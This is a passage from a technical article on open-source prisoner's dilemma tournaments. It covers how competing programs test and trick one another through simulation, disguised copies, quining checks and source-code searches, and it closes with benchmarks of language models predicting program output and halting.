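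CheeseBot, which tied for first place in the 2014 tournament, used a more elaborate check for mirror-like opponents. To pass, an opponent had to defect against DefectBot and cooperate with a stand-in that played tit-for-tat but defected against CooperateBot and DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails this check by cooperating with DefectBot, and DefectBot fails by defecting against the special stand-in. JusticeBot fails too, because it runs the special stand-in against CooperateBot, gets D and defects. Quinn's entry would also have failed, since it cooperated only with CooperateBot. A mirror program passes because it makes the same move that the stand-in makes against it.

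CheeseBot needed this check because its main method was to simulate future rounds to see whether the opponent would punish a defection. A mirror program copies its opponent's current move and doesn't punish earlier ones, so it would have seemed safe to exploit in those simulations.

### Running the opponent against a disguised copy

Solipsist, who proposed the ε-grounded FairBot in 2013, also proposed running the opponent against itself. The test is meant to expose programs that cooperate only with copies of their own text.

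1. Make two programs, Y and Z, that behave exactly like the opponent but have very different source code. For example, each could consist of an encrypted block of text, a routine to decrypt it and an instruction to run the result.
2. Run Y against Z.
3. If they don't cooperate, the opponent probably recognises its copies by their text.

If the opponent is a CliqueBot, Y compares Z's code with the CliqueBot's original text, finds no match and defects. Two ε-grounded FairBots still cooperate despite the disguise. Programs that work only by running their opponents respond the same way to any two programs that behave identically, which Cooper and colleagues list as an advantage.

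DefectBot also fails the test, but running the opponent against an undisguised copy of itself can separate the two cases, since CliqueBot cooperates with its copy and DefectBot doesn't. Plain mirror programs cause more trouble because Y and Z run each other until the time is up, so a tester should not count a time-out as a failure.

Some programs that compare texts still pass. One participant suggested putting a text comparison in front of any other strategy, so that the program cooperates with exact copies and otherwise follows the rest of its code. When Y meets Z, the comparison fails and the rest of the code decides. A stranger will face that same code in a real match, so the test gives useful information in this case. Solipsist acknowledged that a program could still escape detection by using a more complicated handshake that survives the disguise.

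The test also relies on the rule that programs don't receive their own source code. If they did, Y could check whether its text had changed and behave well during the test. When solipsist pointed this out, Mennen decided to keep the rule, although several participants found quining a nuisance.

### Entry K's quining test

The rule about source code made another test possible, because mirror programs had to quine, or reproduce their own source, unlike CooperateBots and RandomBots. Entry K, by the participant selbram, was a mirror program that also checked whether its opponent could quine. Selbram explained in the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that the main aim was to make K defect against programs that didn't simulate their opponents in any meaningful way.

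This test is sensible in principle, since quining code is a sign that a program's choice may depend on its opponent's. But HonoreDB, whose own entry had cooperated with K and got nothing, pointed out that an author's original text often differs slightly from the copy it produces, although that copy then reproduces itself exactly. K could therefore reach different answers about the same opponent.

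1. In the real match, K receives the original text. The copy it produces is slightly different, so K defects.
2. When the opponent simulates K, it passes K the copy. This copy reproduces itself exactly, so K can cooperate.
3. The opponent gets C from its simulation and cooperates, and K takes 3 points.

HonoreDB wasn't sure whether K had won this way or by luck. Selbram confirmed that K checked for proper quining, but had expected many more mirror programs and much more mutual cooperation. In the published results, K defected against all 20 opponents, so it behaved exactly like a DefectBot even though it was meant to find partners.

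Another entrant, BloodyShrimp, exploited the same difference on purpose, with a program that recorded the size of the opponent's code and defected if it changed between the original and the copy. An author can defend against both programs by running the quining code once and submitting its output.

### How many runs are enough

A random opponent can pass any of these tests by luck. A RandomBot that cooperates half the time has a one in four chance of cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting against DefectBot, as a mirror program does. Repeating the tests reduces this risk.

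Suppose a tester runs its opponent repeatedly against CooperateBot and always gets C. If the opponent defected 5% of the time, it would have a 0.95ⁿ chance of returning C in all n runs. This chance falls below 5% at the 59th run, so the tester needs 59 runs without a defection to rule out, with 95% confidence, a defection rate of 5% or more. The next table gives the number of runs needed for other rates, and how quickly the opponent must answer for them to fit into half of the tester's ten seconds.

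| Defection rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Longest time per run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 second |
| 20% | 14 | 0.36 seconds |
| 10% | 29 | 0.17 seconds |
| 5% | 59 | 0.08 seconds |
| 1% | 299 | 0.02 seconds |

Short programs can run quickly, but an opponent that does its own simulations may not. If each run takes a second, five seconds allows only five runs. Cooperation in all five is enough to rule out a defection rate of about 45% or more.

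A tester rarely needs 59 runs. An opponent that defects against 5% of cooperators and against every defector has a p − q of 0.95, far above the threshold of 1/2, so the tester should clearly cooperate with it. The tester mainly needs to distinguish such opponents from ones that play at random.

Ten runs can do this fairly well. Suppose the tester runs the opponent five times against CooperateBot and five times against DefectBot, and cooperates if the opponent plays C at least four times against CooperateBot and D at least four times against DefectBot. A RandomBot that plays C or D with equal probability passes about 3.5% of the time, while an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 passes about 92% of the time.

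The exact rule matters. One participant planned to run each opponent against five DefectBots, each with a different junk string added, and to defect if the opponent cooperated with any of them. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 would fail this test 41% of the time because it would cooperate outright at least once. The participant foresaw this problem and considered adding a check for a mirror program that had cooperated by chance.

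A commenter on the 2013 results suggested simulating the opponent ten times and treating it as random if the split between cooperation and defection was 6–4 or closer. This identifies an even-odds RandomBot about two thirds of the time. In another 17% of cases, the RandomBot cooperates at least seven times and looks like a cooperator. A RandomBot that defects 80% of the time is identified in only 12% of cases, but this hardly matters because in nearly all the other cases it looks like a defector, and defecting is the right reply anyway.

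All these figures describe only how the opponent plays against the stand-in. If the tester had time to wait for its answers, Quinn's entry would cooperate with CooperateBot in all 59 runs and then defect in the real match.

### An opponent that can tell the difference

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* (August 2026) describes an attempt to avoid nested simulations by checking whether the opponent is "nice", meaning that it doesn't try to exploit a program it expects to cooperate. The first version, NiceProbeSimulator, uses the same rule as JusticeBot. It runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent plays C.

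The post describes a very short program, AntiNiceProbeSimulator, that defeats it. This program runs its opponent with an empty value where the opponent expects another program. It copies the opponent's answer if it gets one, and defects if the opponent produces an error.

1. NiceProbeSimulator runs AntiNiceProbeSimulator against CooperateBot.
2. CooperateBot ignores its input, so the empty value causes no error and it returns C. AntiNiceProbeSimulator copies the C.
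3. NiceProbeSimulator concludes that its opponent is nice, and cooperates.
4. In the real match, AntiNiceProbeSimulator gives NiceProbeSimulator the empty value. NiceProbeSimulator tries to run it as a program, which causes an error, so AntiNiceProbeSimulator defects and gets 3 points.

The post concludes that, in general, "any test run against a naive strategy can be spotted", and that patching this particular trick won't help. A naive strategy here is one that doesn't look at its opponent.

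An obvious patch is to make NiceProbeSimulator return C when it receives an empty value. An opponent can get around this by using DefectBot in place of the empty value. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and NiceProbeSimulator doesn't, so the answers still differ. To hide that difference, the stand-in would have to defect against DefectBot. It would then no longer be naive, because it would have to examine its opponent in some way, like the higher-ranked mimics. An opponent could still look for another program that the stand-in and the tester treat differently. A stand-in that treated every program exactly as the tester does couldn't be told apart from the tester, but running the opponent against it would bring back the regress.

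So the lesson is right in principle, but it doesn't mean that opponents will usually spot the test. The opponent's author has to guess what difference to look for, and a wrong guess can lose points. AntiNiceProbeSimulator does badly against ε-grounded FairBots, which also produce an error when they try to run an empty value. At ε = 0.1 it averages 1.28 points against them, where a mirror program would get 2. Compared with a mirror program, it gains a point against each NiceProbeSimulator and loses 0.72 against each of these FairBots, so it comes out ahead only if there are at least about three NiceProbeSimulators for every four FairBots.

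### Disguising the stand-in

Some opponents might recognise a stand-in just by its length. A 2013 participant considered writing a program that would loop forever if the opposing code was short, because short code probably meant that a more complex program was running a test. A tester can respond by padding the stand-in or obscuring what it does. HonoreDB's entry disguised its DefectBot for this reason. The entry defected if the opponent cooperated in both test runs, and otherwise acted as a mirror program.

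Disguising the stand-in helps against opponents that check for familiar text or unusually short programs, but not against one that runs the stand-in to see how it behaves. A CooperateBot with a thousand lines of padding still cooperates with DefectBot, and the opponent can detect this in one run.

Disguising the stand-in also fails if the opponent recognises the tester's code. The 2013 sample entry was public, so anyone could have written a program that defects against that exact code and cooperates with everything else. Such a program would cooperate with any stand-in, however well disguised, and then defect in the real match. This is a reason to keep a tester's code secret until the tournament, as most of the 2013 entrants did. A secret program can still be vulnerable to an opponent that tests its behaviour.

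### Is exploiting CooperateBot a bad sign?

JusticeBot defects if its opponent defects against CooperateBot. The 2013 entrants disagreed about whether defecting against CooperateBot should count against a program. One participant called cooperating with CooperateBot "utterly insane in context", and under the decision rule, defecting against it is the better choice in a single match.

The counterargument is that cooperating with CooperateBot sends a signal to other programs. If CooperateBots are rare, a program gives up few points by sending the signal, and it may win cooperation from opponents that check for it. But the same participant pointed out that if sending the signal gives up so little, testers should recognize this and choose a harder test. Quinn's entry supports the objection, since it sent the signal and then defected.

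The test can also cause the defection it is meant to detect. PrudentBot would cooperate with a program whose cooperation depended on PrudentBot's, but PrudentBot ends up in mutual defection with JusticeBot and with every fixed-depth mimic above rank 0.

Suppose that in the earlier field of a hundred, 20 of the 40 conditional cooperators behave like mirror programs and the other 20 like PrudentBot. The rest are 20 CooperateBots and 40 DefectBots. JusticeBot gains 20 points over always defecting by cooperating with the mirror programs, but loses those points by also cooperating with the CooperateBots. If it also required opponents to defect against DefectBot, it would keep the whole gain, though it would still fail to cooperate with the 20 PrudentBots.

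Some entrants chose their strategies with such tests in mind. One of the three people who submitted a CooperateBot in 2013 had first simulated the contest in Python, using many of the strategies described in the discussion. CooperateBot ranked fairly high in the simulation because many of those strategies checked whether their opponent cooperated with CooperateBot. Another entrant, nshepperd, had planned to exploit CooperateBots but removed that code because it would have made JusticeBots defect. With three CooperateBots in the field, nshepperd gave up 3 points by removing it, and said afterwards that the change looked like a bad idea. It would have raised nshepperd's score only if it had led more than three opponents to cooperate that would otherwise have defected.

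## Clues in the opponent's source code

A 2013 entry could search its opponent's source code without running any of it. A search takes a tiny fraction of the ten seconds, can't start a regress, and gives the opponent no chance to stall. But the features that are easiest to search for, such as names, spacing and comments, don't affect how a program plays, so an author can put a friendly clue in a program that defects.

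### Matching texts

CliqueBot checks whether its opponent's source code is an exact copy of its own, so changing a single space makes the test fail. In 2013 a participant suggested ignoring differences that don't affect how the code runs, such as variable names. No program can recognise every pair of equivalent programs, so the participant proposed a fast test that would miss some. A program could also score how similar its opponent's source code is to its own instead of requiring an exact match.

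Another participant, ThrustVectoring, proposed comparing only the first 117 characters. Everyone in a group would start their program with the same passage, which cooperates with any program that starts the same way, and then add their own strategy for other opponents. Someone replied that a program could keep the passage but override it, for example by redefining "true" to mean "false". The rules didn't allow entrants to share code anyway, so a third participant suggested agreeing on a number instead and cooperating with any opponent whose source contains 1415926535.

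An agreed number leaves a group open to exploitation, because its members cooperate with any program that contains the number, whether or not that program cooperates in return. In the decision rule, p and q are then both 1, so the best reply is to include the number and defect, which earns 3 points instead of 2. CliqueBot doesn't have this weakness because its test also covers the part of the code that picks the move. A group can keep its number secret from outsiders, who have to submit their programs before they see anyone else's code, but any member can still defect. After the 2013 contest, BloodyShrimp, whose entry tried to recognise itself, invited future entrants who might meet it to put the token "LightninRoy" in their source, which anyone planning to defect could also do.

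The CloneBots, a group in *The Darwin Game*, used a much stricter check, but a member called Multicore still got past it after spending more than eight hours looking for a way. In that game, which was not a prisoner's dilemma, two programs each named a number from 0 to 5 every turn and scored their own number if the total was 5 or less. The group's programs shared their main code, and each program also had a section, the payload, for its member's own code. A program counted as a clone if its code before the payload matched the shared version and every line after that began with at least eight spaces.

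1. Before comparing two programs, the check tidied their text. It used a standard Python function to divide the text into lines, then rejoined them with ordinary line breaks.
2. That function also divides text at an obscure character called the group separator. Python itself doesn't treat this character as the end of a line.
3. Multicore replaced the line breaks after the first comment with group separators. The check turned them back into line breaks and found the shared code.
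4. When the program ran, Python treated the whole passage as one long comment and skipped it, so Multicore's own code ran instead.

Multicore's program still cooperated with clones until a late "showdown" round, but it ignored the group's strategy for playing everyone else. The tidying was meant to stop harmless differences, such as tabs, from separating honest members, but it created the hole. The group's organiser had deliberately left an obvious flaw in the check, planning to ask whoever reported it to look for subtler ones. One member reported it late in the week, but the organiser didn't trust them enough to ask.

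### Words and symbols

A program can search its opponent's source for a single symbol without any prior agreement. A participant in 2013 proposed TabooBot, which defects if the opponent's source contains the symbol D and cooperates otherwise. TabooBot has to refer to D indirectly, or it would defect against its own copy. The test makes some sense because DefectBot needs a D, while an ε-grounded FairBot only passes on moves that its opponent returns. But CooperateBot doesn't need a D either, so TabooBot cooperates with it and misses the point it could have gained by defecting. TabooBot also defects against any conditional cooperator written as "if the answer is C, return C, otherwise return D".

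A program can also defect without having a D in its source. In reply, someone described IncrediblyInnocentBot, which searches its opponent's code for quoted symbols and returns one that isn't C. If the opponent's author has planted decoys, IncrediblyInnocentBot can run the opponent against a few simple programs and remember any answer other than C. DefectBot would be the most useful program for this, but IncrediblyInnocentBot can't write a DefectBot without a D. An easier method, not mentioned in the reply, is to have Scheme build the symbol from the character code for D, which is 68.

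Searching for particular words is no more reliable. Entry U in 2013, SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, which finished last, searched for "quine", "eval" and "thread". According to a participant's analysis under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, U cooperated with entry K because K's code contained "quine". It would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot, because its code contains none of the three words. The word "quine" was a fair clue to K's method, since K was a mirror program with an extra test, but K defected against everyone.

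"Eval" is a somewhat better clue than "quine", because an author can give a quining function any name, but a Scheme program normally needs eval to run its opponent's code. But the presence of eval shows only that a program can run something, not how it uses the result.

Because the top three entries in 2013 all chose at random, a commenter wondered why nobody had searched opponents' code for the word "random". That search would have easily caught them, although another random entry had somewhat disguised its randomness. It would also have flagged every ε-grounded FairBot, which draws a random number each time it runs. For the next contest, Sniffnoy planned a narrower rule that would count a request for a random number as a defection only if it gave no upper limit or a limit above about 1,000. K would have failed this test because it asked for a number without a limit, though only to produce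 a 1-in-100 chance.

### What the code lacks

A more useful search checks whether the opponent's code ever uses its input, the variable that holds the source code of the program it is playing against. A conditional cooperator needs this input because it can't respond to its opponent without it. In the 2013 thread, wedrifid suggested defecting if the opponent never uses its input and otherwise acting as a mirror program. This detects plain CooperateBots, DefectBots and RandomBots in one pass, without running any of them.

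In the earlier field of a hundred, with 40 conditional cooperators, 20 CooperateBots and 40 DefectBots, this search would separate the groups perfectly and earn 1.80 points a match. But if each DefectBot contained a pointless line that mentions the input, a program that cooperates with everything that passes the search would score 0 against all 40, and its average would fall to 1.40, the same as always defecting. Wedrifid's version loses less because it runs the opponent before it cooperates.

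Even people can get this check wrong. One commenter on the 2013 results thought the three CooperateBots simulated something before cooperating, and guessed that this made them look too complicated to exploit. BloodyShrimp pointed out that they did nothing except cooperate. The commenter had misread a function's parameter list, which names its inputs.

Multicore's program in *The Darwin Game* simulated an opponent only if its source code had at most two opening parentheses. Every entry needed two to define its required functions. An opponent with no others couldn't call a function in the usual way, so it couldn't easily use random numbers or set a trap for programs that simulated it. Adding friendly text doesn't help an opponent pass, because the filter only counts parentheses. Multicore suspected that someone could still get a trap through, but hadn't told anyone about the filter and thought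 it safe enough. Multicore was right that a trap could get through, since a Python feature called a decorator calls a function without parentheses.

The filter could also reject harmless programs. The organiser's template had a third opening parenthesis after the program's name, so any program that kept it would have failed the filter, however simple the rest of its code was. This was a minor problem for Multicore, whose program had a separate strategy for opponents it didn't simulate.

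### String checks in very short programs

The tournament described in Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* limited each entry to 240 characters of JavaScript, which left little room for more than simple checks. The payoffs were the same as in 2013, but each match lasted between 1 and 100 games. Programs received both players' source code and the history of the match, and could run other code. If all 42 valid entries had cooperated throughout, each would have scored 84 points.

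Three entries chose their move just by searching the opponent's source.

| Cooperates if the opponent's source | Score |
|---|---|
| is identical, or doesn't contain "Math" | 48.0 |
| is longer than 15 characters | 50.1 |
| contains "r = 1" | 55.0 |

"Math" is part of JavaScript's usual instruction for random numbers. The length check excludes DefectBot, whose code is just "r = 0;", but it also excludes CooperateBot. The instruction to cooperate is "r = 1", so the last entry cooperates with CooperateBot, which it should exploit. All three scored higher than CooperateBot (42.3) and RandomBot (45.8) but lower than DefectBot (57.0) and the average for all entries (59.5).

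Multicore also won this tournament, with 85.5 points. The winning program passes all three checks. It is much longer than 15 characters, doesn't contain "Math", and ends with "r = 1", in an instruction that runs only if there is an error. No other equals sign in the program has spaces around it, and with only 240 characters available, Multicore probably added those spaces to pass the third check. The program defects against all three of these entries in every game, earning 3 points each time. The entries' moves don't depend on earlier ones, so they never retaliate.

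Another submission counted the ones and zeros in its opponent's code. The winning program contains no zeros. Where it needs the value 0, it uses "+!1", which takes three characters instead of one.

Filan, who entered this tournament, recalled that many entrants cooperated with any program containing a string that was supposed to mean "I will cooperate with you". He granted that this doesn't quite make sense on reflection, but thought simple checks were better than nothing for people who couldn't fit a clever program into the limit. Oesterheld called similar checks in an earlier tournament, which he thought was from about 2014, "a little bit nonsense" because they don't track the strategic situation. He also thought that tournament's winner had contained the right words and defected anyway. If he meant the 2013 contest, that description fits K better than the winner, which chose at random.

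The scores mostly support Oesterheld. The three string checks scored higher than cooperating with everyone, but DefectBot beat all of them with six characters of code. The string checks did poorly partly because they ignored the history, so they might have done better in a tournament of single matches. Reading code could still work. An entry by DaemonicSigil came fifth with 71.3 points, and Multicore described it as a static analysis program, meaning one that works out what code can do without simply running it. Some of the other leading programs used a list of prepared responses to particular opponents. Most of the code was public before the deadline, so entrants could study it themselves, and their programs only had to look up an identity number.

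Oesterheld prefers programs that respond to an opponent's behaviour rather than to how its code is written. Filan pointed out that the two are hard to separate. For example, two CliqueBots that express the same rule in a different order behave differently, because each cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own.

### A visible branch that cooperates

An author can also make a program easier to read. In the 2013 thread, So8res told other entrants that his program would check whether theirs returned its move using a conditional with cooperation as the first option. In Scheme, this looks like `(if <condition> 'C ...)`. His program might then cooperate, depending on the condition, and would defect against anything else. He advised putting as little code as possible before the `'C`, because a cautious opponent might defect if it had to search for it.

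Another participant promised to do this, then showed how they would have exploited it.

```
(let ([eq? (lambda (left right) #f)])
  (if (eq? 1 1)
      'C
      ; rest of the program
      ))
```

The first line redefines eq?, Scheme's equality test, so that it always returns false. The condition appears to test whether 1 equals 1, which would make the program always cooperate, but with the new eq? the program skips the C and runs whatever comes next, which could be an instruction to defect.

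So8res replied that it wouldn't have worked. His first attempt at an analyser began by rewriting the opponent's code in a standard form, turning every kind of conditional into a plain "if", and recorded which names the opponent had redefined. This made the first branch easy to find. But he said that working out whether the branch's condition is true is not much easier than working out whether the whole program returns C or D, and that simulation was the better idea. The branch shows that the program can cooperate, but many programs with such a branch will still defect.

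### What entrants say about their own programs

So8res's announcement was evidence about his program, but the rules didn't require entrants to describe their programs truthfully. People could use such descriptions to guess what kinds of programs would compete, but the programs couldn't use them directly because they received source code without its author's name.

The clearest false statement came from wubbles, who announced a JusticeBot but submitted its opposite. Other people planned around the claim. It was one reason So8res advised starting fixed-depth mimics at rank 3, because exceptions written to exploit the announced JusticeBot might also exploit a rank-1 mimic.

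A sincere statement can also turn out to be worthless. Sniffnoy announced that redefining Scheme's syntax would count as a defection, but never submitted a program. No entrant redefined the syntax, and Sniffnoy didn't know whether the warning had influenced anyone.

Public discussion is also incomplete. One of the people who submitted a CooperateBot had seen much more in the comments about enforcing cooperation than about exploiting weak programs, and expected the field to be the same. Another commenter asked whether this entrant had really expected people designing exploiters to talk about their plans. An entrant who estimates the field from public discussion will probably expect too many conditional cooperators.

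Statements would be better evidence if the organiser's software checked them. The commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* who proposed this also considered letting a program guarantee that it will cooperate with any program that carries the same guarantee. Software can't recognise every equivalent version of a guarantee, so the wording would have to be identical, and entrants would need to negotiate it before the contest. CliqueBot has a similar problem, but it needs the whole program to match, not only the guarantee.

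### Tracing what the code can do

Static analysis examines how the parts of a program fit together instead of searching for words. Early in the 2013 contest, BloodyShrimp tried a simple form that looked for variables whose value came from eval, then for variables that depended on those, and so on. This can show whether the result of running other code could reach the program's final answer, but not how it would affect that answer.

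Sniffnoy's unfinished program, which was supposed to measure that difference, needed more detail. It would rewrite the opponent's code to return a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, then run the rewritten code. For an opponent that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise copies Sniffnoy's program, the rewritten code would run both branches and return "1%: always C; 99%: depends on my move". It had to run parts of the code because it could otherwise count a branch that never happens, such as one that follows "if 0 equals 1".

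This method fails if the opponent changes the value of a variable. Suppose each branch stores its answer in a variable called "result" instead of returning it. Running the first branch sets "result" to "always C". Running the second replaces this with "depends on my move", and the 1% disappears. To prevent this, Sniffnoy's program would have had to track every variable separately for each branch.

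Three of the 21 entries changed variables in this way, and one of them also used a type of loop that Sniffnoy's program couldn't have handled. The four longest entries all used parallel threads and a notation for inserting computed values into quoted code. Some of them were serious attempts at conditional cooperation, so an analyser that couldn't read them would miss some of the opponents it was meant to find.

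One option is to count anything unfamiliar as a defection. Wedrifid recommended forbidding everything at first, then using the remaining time to permit whatever the program could learn to verify. BloodyShrimp objected that this would cause too many mutual defections to win in a field with enough mirror-like programs. Both points are sound, and which matters more depends on the field. A language model that reads code doesn't need a list of permitted features, but a 2013 entry had to fit its whole analyser into one Scheme function.

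An analyser that is clever enough to recognise good partners may be too complicated for them to recognise. Sniffnoy's program needed some of the features that it was supposed to count as defections, although in a part of its code that it would never have to analyse. Wedrifid said a program should be clever enough to understand many others and simple enough for less clever programs to understand. Several people therefore suggested a smaller language for any second contest, without threads or clocks and with only one way to set a variable and one kind of loop.

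Nshepperd submitted a program meant to test whether the opponent would cooperate if nshepperd's program cooperated. It ran the opponent's code with its own replacement for eval. The real eval takes an optional second input that specifies which definitions to use, but the replacement required that input, so nshepperd's program crashed whenever an opponent called eval without it.

### Replacing the opponent's simulations with C

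*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an inspector called NiceProbeInspector. In the post's Python code, "opponent(self)" means "run my opponent against me". NiceProbeInspector replaces this call with C, then checks whether the opponent can still defect. The reasoning is that a program that isn't trying to exploit anyone defects only because a simulation returned D. BudgetBot can defeat this inspector by running out of time.

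Against an ε-grounded FairBot, it works as follows.

1. The FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise returns the result of "opponent(self)".
2. NiceProbeInspector replaces "opponent(self)" with C, so both branches now return C.
3. The edited program has no way to return D, so NiceProbeInspector cooperates.
4. In its own turn, the FairBot either cooperates outright or runs NiceProbeInspector, which repeats this short analysis and returns C. The FairBot copies the C.

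Both get 2 points, and each side runs at most one simulation. This is still a kind of proof, but a much easier one than FairBot needs. Such proofs are usually difficult because the opponent's choice depends on what it works out about the program that is trying to prove something about it. The edit removes this circularity and leaves a few lines that don't refer to NiceProbeInspector.

But CooperateBot passes too, so NiceProbeInspector cooperates with it and scores one point less than it would by defecting. Substituting D as well as C, as in the earlier method for estimating p − q, would distinguish CooperateBot from the FairBot.

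An early version replaced every simulation of NiceProbeInspector with C, including simulations against other programs. The post shows how AntiNiceProbeInspector exploits this. It simulates its opponent against DefectBot, cooperates if the opponent does, and otherwise defects. The replacement changes the result of that simulation to C, so AntiNiceProbeInspector appears to cooperate. In the real match, the simulated NiceProbeInspector defects against DefectBot, so AntiNiceProbeInspector defects and gets 3 points.

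The corrected version replaces only "opponent(self)" and treats any other simulation as unknown, so it does not cooperate with AntiNiceProbeInspector. It also fills in its own source code as the opponent's input, which determines the result of any check the opponent makes on who it is playing. For example, it can predict that a CliqueBot will find no match and defect.

The correction also makes NiceProbeInspector defect against JusticeBot, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot. NiceProbeInspector cooperates with CooperateBot, so JusticeBot cooperates and NiceProbeInspector gets 3 points. Defecting is right under the decision rule because JusticeBot's choice doesn't depend on what NiceProbeInspector does in their match. But NiceProbeInspector chooses correctly only by luck, since it defects against anything it can't analyse. It also defects against FairBot, which searches for proofs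 and never runs its opponent, and that mistake loses it a point.

The method works only if the language restricts what programs can do with the opponent's code. The post proposes forbidding programs from giving the opponent a second name, copying it or making its name refer to something else. If a mirror program names its opponent "dummy" and runs "dummy(self)", NiceProbeInspector doesn't recognize the call as one it should replace with C, so it defects against a good partner. It is more dangerous when a program makes the name "opponent" refer to DefectBot and returns the result of "opponent(self)". This program looks exactly like a mirror program, so NiceProbeInspector replaces the call with C and cooperates, but the real program always defects.

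These restrictions would have been hard to apply in 2013, when mirror programs had to quine, because an inspector would first have had to work out that the quining code produced a copy of the opponent.

Even with the restrictions in place, two NiceProbeInspectors defect against each other because each is left with an analyser that it can't analyse. The edit changes nothing, since NiceProbeInspectors are designed to avoid simulation and never run "opponent(self)".

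A possible repair is for NiceProbeInspector to recognise when its opponent is also inspecting it, and to replace the result of that inspection with C. But its twin inspects an edited version of it, so the repair would have to cover edited versions too. An exploiter could then rewrite NiceProbeInspector's code to "return D", inspect the rewritten version, and defect when it finds that this version defects. The repair would replace the result of that inspection with C, making the exploiter look cooperative. To tell its twin from the exploiter, NiceProbeInspector would have to judge whether an edit was a fair way to test what it would do.

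CliqueBot's test offers a partial solution. ThrustVectoring argued in 2013 that almost any program improves if it first checks whether its opponent is an exact copy of itself and cooperates if so. With this check, two identical NiceProbeInspectors would cooperate, but two written by different people would still defect.

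## Language models that read the opponent's program

A language model can answer a question such as "Will this program cooperate with mine?" about any source code, whereas a rule-based analyser can handle only the kinds of code its author prepared it for. The model doesn't run the code, so an endless loop or a sleep instruction can't delay it, but its answer isn't guaranteed to be right.

The programs entered in the 2013 tournament couldn't have called a language model, because they had no network access. A tournament could allow such calls, or entrants could ask a model about published code before the deadline. In the experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a call typically took between a few seconds and a minute, so some would have exceeded the 2013 limit of ten seconds.

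### Predicting whether a strategy cooperates

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner built the SPARC benchmark from 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in a public Python library. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, and 85 of them use random numbers. A model received the source code of one strategy and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to find the right answer.

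They tested twelve models, with these percentages of correct answers. The last two models always reason before answering.

| Model | Answers at once | Reasons first | Reasons first, all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2 | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4 | 75.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 59.8 | 83.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 68.5 | 83.0 | 75.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
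| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4 | 80.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60.2 | 82.2 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.6 | 83.4 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| o4-mini | – | 87.6 | 84.2 |

Without reasoning, Mistral Small did worse than a coin toss. Scrambling the names of all variables, functions and classes made little difference to the best models, but GPT-4.1 nano lost 13 points. The models were less accurate on strategies that use random numbers. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, since a random strategy can cooperate for ten rounds in one run and defect in the next run.

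SPARC and JusticeBot both check whether the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. JusticeBot does this by running the opponent's code, which for these strategies is quicker and more accurate than asking a language model, as SPARC does. The check also can't distinguish CooperateBot from tit-for-tat, because both always cooperate with a cooperator.

Suppose that all 40 conditional cooperators in the earlier field of a hundred cooperate with CooperateBot. A program relying on a model that answered SPARC's question perfectly would cooperate with them and with the 20 CooperateBots, averaging 1.60 points. If the model instead identified conditional cooperators, with only 88% accuracy on each group, the program would average 1.68 points, so the errors would lose fewer points than asking the wrong question.

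SPARC also leaves out the hardest opponents to predict, which are programs that are themselves trying to predict the model's answer. Its strategies come from a tradition in which players see each other's past moves but not each other's code.

### Longer runs

Newer models can predict much more than a yes or no, but they make more errors when the program runs longer. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) built 400 test cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. For each case, a model had to predict the exact output for two inputs, one of which made the program run longer. For the longer run, it also had to predict the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. One program repeats its loop five times in the shorter run and 1,002 times in the longer one.

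The most accurate model was GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning. Its error rates were as follows, counting only the questions it answered.

| Task | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output, shorter run | 7.0% | 53.8% |
| Output, longer run | 23.0% | 67.1% |
| Variables during the loop | 34.5% | 92.2% |
| Variables after the loop | 36.5% | 87.4% |

The error rate of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose from 18% on the shorter runs to 56% on the longer ones, even with high reasoning. The longer inputs also changed which parts of the code ran and what the answers looked like, so length may not explain the whole difference. On the 120 questions about one routine from a network analysis library, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 right, and the models got none right in the other six settings.

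The number of branches in the source code had no consistent relationship with errors. A short, simple-looking program can therefore be hard to predict if it runs for a long time. A tournament program has only two normal outputs, which should make prediction easier, but a defector could make its move depend on a long calculation. High reasoning may also be too slow for a match, since Chen and colleagues allowed up to an hour for each answer.

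### Endless loops and proofs

Before running an opponent's program, it is useful to know whether the run will finish. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if each of 2,328 C programs from a software verification contest would stop on every possible input. Models were graded by F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on programs that always stop and 0.97 on programs that may not. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, scored 0.73 and 0.49. On an easier set of programs translated into Python, *CWM* (2025) reports about 94% correct answers for two smaller reasoning models.

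GPT-5 erred more often on long programs. The programs it wrongly expected to stop averaged about 13,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 4,400 for those it correctly expected to stop. It made almost no errors on programs in categories such as loops, arrays and recursion, but failed on 15% of one group of programs that used parallel threads, as the longest 2013 entries did.

Sultan and colleagues also asked each model about each program ten times and recorded "unknown" unless all the answers agreed. They recorded "unknown" for 3% of programs with GPT-5 and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This rule raised Claude's contest score from 2,737 to 3,448 out of a possible 4,079, because the contest deducts 16 or 32 points for a wrong answer and gives at most 2 for a right one. It would help less under the 2013 payoffs, where every mistake loses one point.

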